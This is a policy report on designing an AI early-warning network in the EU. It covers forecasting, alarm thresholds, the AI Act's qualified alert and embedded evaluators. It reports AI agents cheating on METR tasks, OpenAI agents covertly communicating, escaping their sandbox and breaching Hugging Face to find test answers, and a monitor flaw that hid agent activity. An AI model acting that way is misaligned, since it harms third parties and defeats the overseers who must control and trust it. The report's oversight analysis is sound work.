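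The network should expect to lose part of any set of questions to ambiguity and delay, even if the questions are carefully written. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, though some of the others were not yet due.

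AI could do some of the forecasting cheaply. *AI forecasting in 2026* compiles results from four quarterly contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The bots scored worse in every contest, although the gap in one was small enough to be chance. The models behind those bots are now well over a year old, so the network would need to repeat the comparison before deciding how much to rely on AI forecasts.

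### Extending a trend

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst fits a curve to repeated past measurements of a quantity, extends it to a future date and reports a range that reflects the uncertainty. This method works while the forces behind the trend persist and the measurements still mean the same thing.

The best-known AI trend comes from METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do each task, and METR records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

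probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data as of October 2026:

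| Model and release date | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The measure is nearing its upper limit. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

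Measurements lower down the scale have problems too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human times could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true figure might be anywhere from nothing to 60%. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR does not test models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools many engineers use them through, and so may miss much of the improvement in practice. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects involve working with other people.

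A simple calculation shows how much these doubts matter to a forecast. If the horizon doubles every d days, then after x days it is:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(x/d)

METR's current fit for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 85 hours in a year. With the 196-day doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found for the whole period since 2019, it would grow to 44 hours. Uncertainty about the starting point matters even more. At the faster rate, starting from the two ends of Opus 4.6's confidence interval gives 38 and 431 hours. The rate may also change. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning, one source of improvement, takes up a larger share of spending on computation.

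An AI office could still conclude that the length of task agents can manage has grown quickly and will probably keep growing, but it could not responsibly plan around a forecast of the month when they will reach a particular length.

### Scenarios

Scenarios suit questions where a single number would give false confidence. Scenario writers choose a decision and a future date, list the forces that could affect the outcome, and separate the fairly predictable ones from the uncertain ones. They combine the uncertain forces into a few distinct futures and describe how each could come about. Officials then test their plans against every one.

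The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) does this for a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It contains four scenarios for 2036 and a guide for policymakers to stress-test their arrangements. Fraunhofer ISI (2026), a German research institute, wrote scenarios for a group of EU agencies in a short "sprint". It also planned a workshop on what the scenarios meant for the agencies' work, an easily neglected step where scenarios affect decisions.

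In one AI scenario, a freely downloadable model might match the best closed models at hacking within weeks instead of months. Officials could then ask whether the AI Office's safety unit would know whom to call, and whether any of its powers would still help once copies were circulating.

Adding details to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario depends on three independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance of all three is only 34%. Writers can also fail to include what actually happens. Scenarios can't be given Brier scores, so the useful test is whether they exposed a weakness that officials then fixed.

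### How the International AI Safety Report reaches an agreed assessment

Forecasts and test results still need to be interpreted, and the International AI Safety Report is the most developed attempt to do this across countries. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

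Writers divide the subject into questions about what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. They review the published evidence, then draft chapters. They receive comments from outside reviewers and from a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and by international organisations, including the EU and the United Nations. The writers decide what to change and keep control of the content. They note where evidence is thin or experts disagree. They make no policy recommendations, which helps countries with different policies to support the report.

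This kind of agreement has drawbacks. Readers learn that experts disagree, but seldom how many hold each view or what odds they would give, so no one can score the report later as a forecast. The report can also date quickly. Writing for the first edition ended in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much stronger results from its o3 model, so Bengio added a note before publication in January. The team began publishing shorter updates between editions in October 2025.

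### A forecasting routine

A network could add what the International AI Safety Report lacks, at modest cost, by running the same cycle every year.

1. In January, the secretariat turns the results of its horizon scan, and requests from the AI Office, into about 100 dated questions. Most should resolve within a year, so that scoring can begin soon, with some set three and five years ahead. One might be: "How many models will the Commission's public list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk contain on 31 December 2027?" Each question names the source that will settle it and says what happens if that source disappears or, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, cannot produce a reliable number.
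2. AI specialists, superforecasters and people who know the affected fields each give a probability in private, with reasons. They then read one another's anonymous arguments and forecast again. Keeping both sets of answers would show whether discussion helped, which the European Policy Delphi could not.
3. The network publishes the median, the full spread and the exact wording of each question. Members far from the median can add a short dissent, under their own names if they wish. In 2022 such a record would have shown policymakers that AI specialists took rapid progress more seriously than superforecasters did.
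4. Forecasters update every quarter, or sooner after a major release. The network keeps the old figures public, so that nobody can quietly revise a bad forecast.
5. Each January, someone who did not make the forecasts settles the answers and publishes Brier scores by subject and by group. The report compares them with a constant forecast of 50%, a simple extension of past trends and the best AI forecasting system. If the panel cannot beat the trend line on some subject, the network should use the trend line there and spend its experts' time elsewhere.

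Forecasts are harder to score when they prompt action that changes the outcome. If the network forecasts a 60% chance of a serious incident and the AI Office responds by preventing it, the forecast will score worse than if the incident had happened. The network can reduce this problem by asking conditional questions, such as how likely an incident is if the Office takes no new measures by June, and not scoring those whose condition isn't met. It should publish how many questions it leaves unscored, since a forecaster could otherwise excuse almost any false alarm by claiming that the warning prevented the incident.

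## When should the network raise an alarm, and who has to respond?

A forecast becomes useful as a warning once someone has decided which result calls for action and who must act. The network can set its own thresholds with simple arithmetic, but only the law can require anyone to respond. In the EU, the AI Office must deal with a formal alert from the Scientific Panel within two weeks, but it does not have to explain a decision not to act.

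### From indicator to response

An early-warning system has five steps:

1. Someone measures an indicator on a fixed schedule. One example is the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed models at hacking.
2. The network sets a threshold in advance, such as a gap of less than three months.
3. When a measurement crosses the threshold, a different team checks it, for instance by repeating the test with new tasks.
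4. If the result holds, the network sends a warning to a named recipient, stating the evidence, the probability of danger and the action it recommends.
5. The recipient decides what to do by a deadline and records the decision.

The threshold for an alarm has to be set before the measurement is taken. Most indicators worsen gradually, so people who would prefer not to act can usually argue that the latest result is only slightly worse than the one before.

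Test results can provide the earliest signals, sometimes before a model's release, but they cover only the dangers the testers thought of. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out that connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in unpredictable ways. They want governments to link information from after release about which industries build models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

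Usage data could show a risk growing before it causes harm. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting the volume of use in each sector, which would reveal whether a critical industry relied on one model. They also suggest recording how often applications let a model use tools such as a web browser, which would help indicate how much the model could do on its own. But users expect privacy, companies regard such figures as commercially sensitive, and people can run open-weight models on their own hardware without reporting to anyone. If companies supply data voluntarily, the data will also overrepresent those on good terms with the government.

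Incident reports come later, though a report of a near miss can still prevent a worse accident. Stein and colleagues write that reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Civil society groups run databases of AI incidents, but these databases draw on public sources and so miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

Whistleblowers can fill some of that gap. The AI Office opened a secure channel for them in November 2025. One employee may misread the evidence or see only part of it, so a tip is a good reason to start a check but rarely enough for a public warning. To receive tips directly, the network would need its own secure channel and lawyers who could tell people which disclosures the law protects.

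### How sure should the network be?

The network will never be certain, so it needs a rule for deciding when a danger is probable enough to justify a warning. The rule depends on the losses from two kinds of mistake. Let L_false be the loss from a false alarm, including delay to a safe product, wasted staff time and damaged credibility. Let L_miss be the loss from failing to warn about a real danger.

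Suppose the network thinks a model is dangerous with probability p. If it warns, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × L_miss. Warning is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If missing a real threat and raising a false alarm are equally harmful, the network should warn when the probability of a threat exceeds 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and the network should expect many of its warnings to be wrong.

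The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the network requests. Suppose a miss would do 100 units of harm, and that, if groundless, a private question to a developer would do 1 unit, a formal alert 10, and a public call to suspend sales 50. The thresholds would then be about 1%, 9% and 33%. A network with only one kind of alarm would have to either stay silent about modest risks or treat them all as emergencies.

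Setting these costs is partly a political judgement, because it means weighing a company's losses against harm to the public. The network should therefore publish the figures it uses and let officials dispute them before a particular model is in question.

The formula assumes that a warning prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction r, and a false alarm costs as much as before, the threshold becomes

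L_false / (L_false + r × L_miss)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the network should raise an alarm when the probability of danger exceeds 10%, assuming a warning would prevent all the harm. If a warning would prevent only a third of it, the threshold rises to 25%. A network that expects a weak response therefore has reason to stay silent about some dangers that a more responsive office would want to know about.

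### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a screening test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In an average year, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones. Only about 15% of those roughly 12 alarms will be right.

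The network could then give every flagged model a confirmation test, which catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the yearly averages are as follows:

| | Screening test alone | Alarm only if both tests flag the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 1.8 of 2 | 1.62 of 2 |
| Safe models flagged | 9.9 of 198 | 0.99 of 198 |
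| Total alarms | 11.7 | 2.6 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 62% |
| Share of dangerous models missed | 10% | 19% |

The confirmation test makes alarms far more credible but nearly doubles the share of dangerous models that the network misses. Whether the test is worth using depends on the roughly nine models a year that fail screening but then pass confirmation. Each has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, so under the alarm rule the network should warn about them only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

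The network could also respond more mildly. With the costs in the earlier example, a 2% chance is enough to justify asking the developer privately, and a 62% chance is enough to justify publicly calling for sales to be suspended.

In practice, the screening and confirmation tests will seldom be fully independent. A dangerous model may pass both if they use similar questions, or if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If the confirmation test always repeated the screening test's mistakes, the share of correct alarms would stay at 15%. The network would do better to confirm results by a different method, such as examining records of real use, than to run more questions of the same kind.

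Nobody knows how many models are dangerous either, and the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on that number. If ten of the 200 were dangerous instead of two, nearly half of the alarms from the screening test alone would be right.

### The EU's qualified alert

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Scientific Panel can already send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. It may do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of proof, which suits early warning, but the first ground is more demanding because the risk must be concrete and identifiable. For example, a general decline in how well people can monitor new models might not count as a concrete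 risk from any one of them.

An alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the Panel's reasons. It can include information that the Panel gathered on its own initiative.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. A simple majority of all members must then approve it, which means 31 votes when the Panel has its full 60 members. The Panel sends alerts through a secure interface and can correct or withdraw them there.

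The AI Office then has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, which range from demanding information to ordering the provider to take the model off the market. The Office must inform the European AI Board before it uses any of these powers, and Panel members are then appointed to advise on the measure. If the Office decides not to use any of them, it closes the alert.

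The Office can postpone the two-week deadline by asking for more information, because this makes the alert incomplete and the clock starts only when an alert is complete. The regulation also requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the Panel's request for information from a company, but not when it closes an alert, even one about a suspected danger to the whole EU.

Two other rules could discourage alerts. When the Office obtains confidential information from a company for the Panel, it may share that information only with the member leading the task and the contributors. An alert needs the votes of 31 members, most of whom might therefore have to rely on colleagues' conclusions. The Commission also pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid.

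Outsiders can contribute evidence but cannot send an alert. At the request of at least three Panel members, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside groups to gather evidence for an alert. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so a hearing suits groups presenting published test results but not whistleblowers. An independent network could also send its findings to individual members, but the regulation does not entitle it to a hearing, a vote or a reply.

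*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts to monitor models for a year, until its own enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the Panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

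No public record shows that the Panel has issued an alert since. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, updated on 5 November 2026, lists alerting among the Panel's core tasks but mentions no alert. The Commission's account of the Panel's 23 November meeting does not mention one either. The Panel could still have issued a confidential alert, because the regulation does not expressly list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish.

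### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious test of these arrangements so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass.

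OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, the agents had turned a software storage tool into an improvised message board. In May an internal team saw one agent using it and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI had an indicator, an alarm and people to check it, but the system failed because those people judged the danger too small to justify stopping.

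The agents later used a previously unknown flaw in the storage tool to reach the internet. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relates Hugging Face's timeline, in which the first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, the evening of 8 July in California. The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company shut them out on 13 July. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

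On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials.

On 1 July, a week before the attack, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report. The panel warned that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would not violate instructions, Rudaw reported. This was correct, but the warning named no company, model or test, so nobody at OpenAI or at a regulator could have used it to stop a particular evaluation.

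The panel then published a brief on the breach on 21 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its technical report. In a United Nations press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

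Nobody had a duty to reply to the panel's brief. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. OpenAI's own investigation partly supports this concern. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their environment when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider uncertainty about the risk a reason for confidence.

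The EU's Scientific Panel, of which Bengio is also a member, discussed such incidents at its special meeting on 9 October. That day, Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen called the existing European rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The AI Office had already begun using those rules. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had attacked outside organisations during tests, had voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests. The Scientific Panel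 contributed questions after its special meeting, and the Commission asked for further details in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the first recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see agents using the message board and reaching the internet | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue | 12 days before |
| 9 July | First recorded action against outside systems | 0 |
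| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 7 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were responsible | 11 |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | 24 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 48 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 74 |
| 9 October | The EU's Scientific Panel holds its special meeting | 92 |

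By early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were undergoing tests when they attacked. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October.

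A qualified alert could have brought an official decision sooner, though it could not have prevented the breach. Acting on the signs in May and June might have prevented it, but only OpenAI's staff or an outsider with deep access could have seen them. Once the cause was public, the Panel had enough information to consider an alert. If 31 members had approved a complete one by the end of July, the AI Office would have had to decide by mid-August whether to act. The Panel's silence is understandable, since it was two months old and the research exemption was in doubt. But because an alert needs 31 votes, the Panel should probably agree in advance how to hold an emergency vote.

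According to Uuk, Virkkunen expects such incidents to recur. Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have signed an open letter asking EU leaders for a firmer response. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, which matters here because much of the public timeline comes from OpenAI.

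### Two duties to respond

Older warning bodies in finance and transport also cannot give orders, but the law requires some of those they advise to respond.

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. When the Board sends a recommendation to a government or supervisor, the recipient must act on it or justify not acting, a rule known as "act or explain". The recipient reports to the Board, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. If the Board finds the explanation inadequate, it tells the Parliament and the Council, in confidence if necessary.

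The rule applies to the Board's recommendations but not to its warnings, and its warnings about housing suggest that this difference matters. In November 2016 the Board warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. In September 2019 it sent recommendations to six of the eight because it judged that they had not dealt with the risks sufficiently. Several had taken some measures, and house prices depend on much besides regulation, so this does not prove that a duty to explain would have worked better. The Board grades compliance separately for each recommendation, so an overall success rate is hard to state.

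The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more. When a recommendation goes to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The replies are public, and the Board grades them as acceptable or unacceptable. Airlines, manufacturers and state governments also receive recommendations, but this duty does not apply to them.

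The safety board reports that recipients have accepted a little over 80% of its roughly 15,000 recommendations since 1967. That is a remarkable record for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the board itself decides what counts as acceptance, and it may avoid recommendations that nobody would adopt. Acceptance can also come very late. After an accident in 1969, the board began calling for automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress made them compulsory on many lines in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

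Stein and colleagues report that accident investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This is probably because regulators and companies need money and skill to carry out good advice. An AI office with too few engineers would also struggle to act on the advice it receives.

| Warning | Who must respond | Deadline | Duty to explain inaction |
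|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert from the EU's Scientific Panel | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | None |
| Recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board | The government or supervisor that receives it | Set in each recommendation | Yes |
| Recommendation from the US transport safety board | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Yes, in public |
| Brief from the UN's AI panel | Nobody | None | None |

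The EU's alert has by far the shortest fixed deadline. Its main gap is that the AI Office has no duty to explain its decisions. The Commission could probably add one by amending its own implementing regulation, without reopening the AI Act. When the AI Office closed an alert, it would have to give the Panel its full reasons and publish a short version once that was safe. If it asked for more information, it would have to say what was missing, and it could pause the deadline only once.

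An independent network cannot send alerts, so it would need one further step. The Panel could promise to vote within a week on any warning from the network that at least three members support. The network would have to use this route sparingly. If it forwarded all 12 alarms from the screening test in the earlier example, the AI Office would spend most of its time explaining why it had taken no action against safe models, and its explanations would soon become a formality. If the network sent two or three well-checked alarms a year, officials could answer each one properly.

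## What access would its evaluators need, and how much could they publish?

The company that builds an AI model holds much of the evidence that would justify a warning about it. Outsiders can test a released model with an ordinary account, but they need access close to an employee's to judge how a company trains its models and uses them internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, but the companies can redact parts of what the evaluators publish.

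### Five levels of access

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of the product | Ordinary users can get the product to do this | The model underneath is unable to do this |
| Unrestricted queries, with safeguards off | The model can do this, and the safeguards usually stop it | The model never does this |
| Model internals | Someone with a copy could remove the safeguards cheaply | The company supervises the model properly |
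| Unreleased versions | This behaviour appeared halfway through training | Staff would notice the behaviour in everyday use |
| Embedded work inside the company | The monitoring system misses this kind of activity | The company has shown the evaluators everything |

Testing a model through its public version costs little, but evaluators can learn little about its abilities from a refusal, because the model may be unable to do the task or a filter may have blocked the answer. Stanford HAI, a university institute that reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies, notes that companies can also restrict testers' accounts, and that many block certain requests in ways that keep researchers from finding safety problems.

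Unrestricted queries let testers ask a version of the model without safeguards as many questions as they like and, ideally, read its raw reasoning. The British institute ran its July hacking tests with the safeguards off. Repeating a test with the safeguards on shows how much protection they add.

No number of queries can prove that a model never misbehaves, however. If it misbehaves in a fraction f of runs, the chance that n independent runs all look clean is

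(1 − f)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in a fraction f of runs, testers need about 3/f runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 3,000 runs for a failure that occurs once in 1,000. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week, they would fail this way about 1,000 times a week, so the company's records can contain far more evidence about rare failures than an outside test could produce.

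Evaluators with access to a model's internals can retrain it, read its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or watch the intermediate calculations behind an answer. They can then look for signs that the model has recognised a test, which its written answers may not reveal. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers who compromise an evaluator's remote access to internals could steal the weights, remove safety controls or insert hidden back doors. They argue that working on site can be safer because evaluators use the company's devices in secure rooms. Similarly, banks inspected by the European Central Bank already give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to their systems.

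Evaluators can have access to a company's models without working inside the company. Several companies shared models on these terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, some of them unreleased. METR asked whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Tests of a model can address means and motive, but opportunity depends on a company's safeguards, so METR also used information from the companies and findings from an exercise inside Anthropic.

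### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. First, a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

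Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But a pilot at Anthropic supports it. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues write that METR found a single software setting that, when changed, caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model through an external interface would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the monitoring software.

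METR and the research group Redwood Research later spent three weeks on a similar exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities there too, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators begin with three tasks. They would check whether monitors cover what internal agents do and whether staff follow up on alarms, test whether agents can get around their restrictions, and look for deception and similar behaviour at every stage of a model's life, including training. If OpenAI had hosted such a team before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, someone outside the company could have questioned the decision to let the evaluation continue after an earlier security alert. The team would still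 have needed the right to see that alert and someone with authority whom it could call.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the main objection, that evaluators can spend weeks inside a company and still have a poor basis for their conclusions. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

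Private documents can be weak evidence too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic supplied non-public material, including more detail about a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the company's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

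Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. "Our agents are well supervised" is too vague to test, but evaluators can work out in advance which records they need to check a claim like "Our monitors reviewed every agent session last month that changed a security setting." A network should agree on such claims with the developer before its staff arrive, because a developer that has seen the results will be tempted to choose easier claims.

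### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in full in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators were to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture.

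OpenAI, which had made a similar promise, signed agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
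| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | One report; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

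METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Anthropic gives them equipment and office space and cannot veto their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese-language report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). This improves on the earlier METR review, in which Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether training rewards models for undermining controls and whether tests can provoke them to do so. The team will also examine whether models have done this in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

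OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models (interpretability), will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this resembles contract work. That seems fair, because a debugging service can make models safer without giving the public an independent check.

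METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both give evaluators free computing, which does benefit them, but much less than a fee would.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz allows that the programme may satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, which were weaker than Altman's promise. These limits may not last, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

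Two of the publication rules will limit what evaluators can report. Transluce can test at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it, although internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's overseers will learn more than the public or any regulator. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one engineer and makes the company answerable for anything it confirms. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the candid conversations that evaluators are embedded to have. Apollo can at least disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

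On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set a stricter standard, with more than 100 signatories. Under it, companies should give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees and protect evaluators from retaliation. Redactions should be temporary and made only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Some signatories work for organisations that want to be embedded evaluators, but the standard is still a useful benchmark. Neither company fully meets it. Transluce's agreement, for example, lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything evaluators learn on site.

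### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

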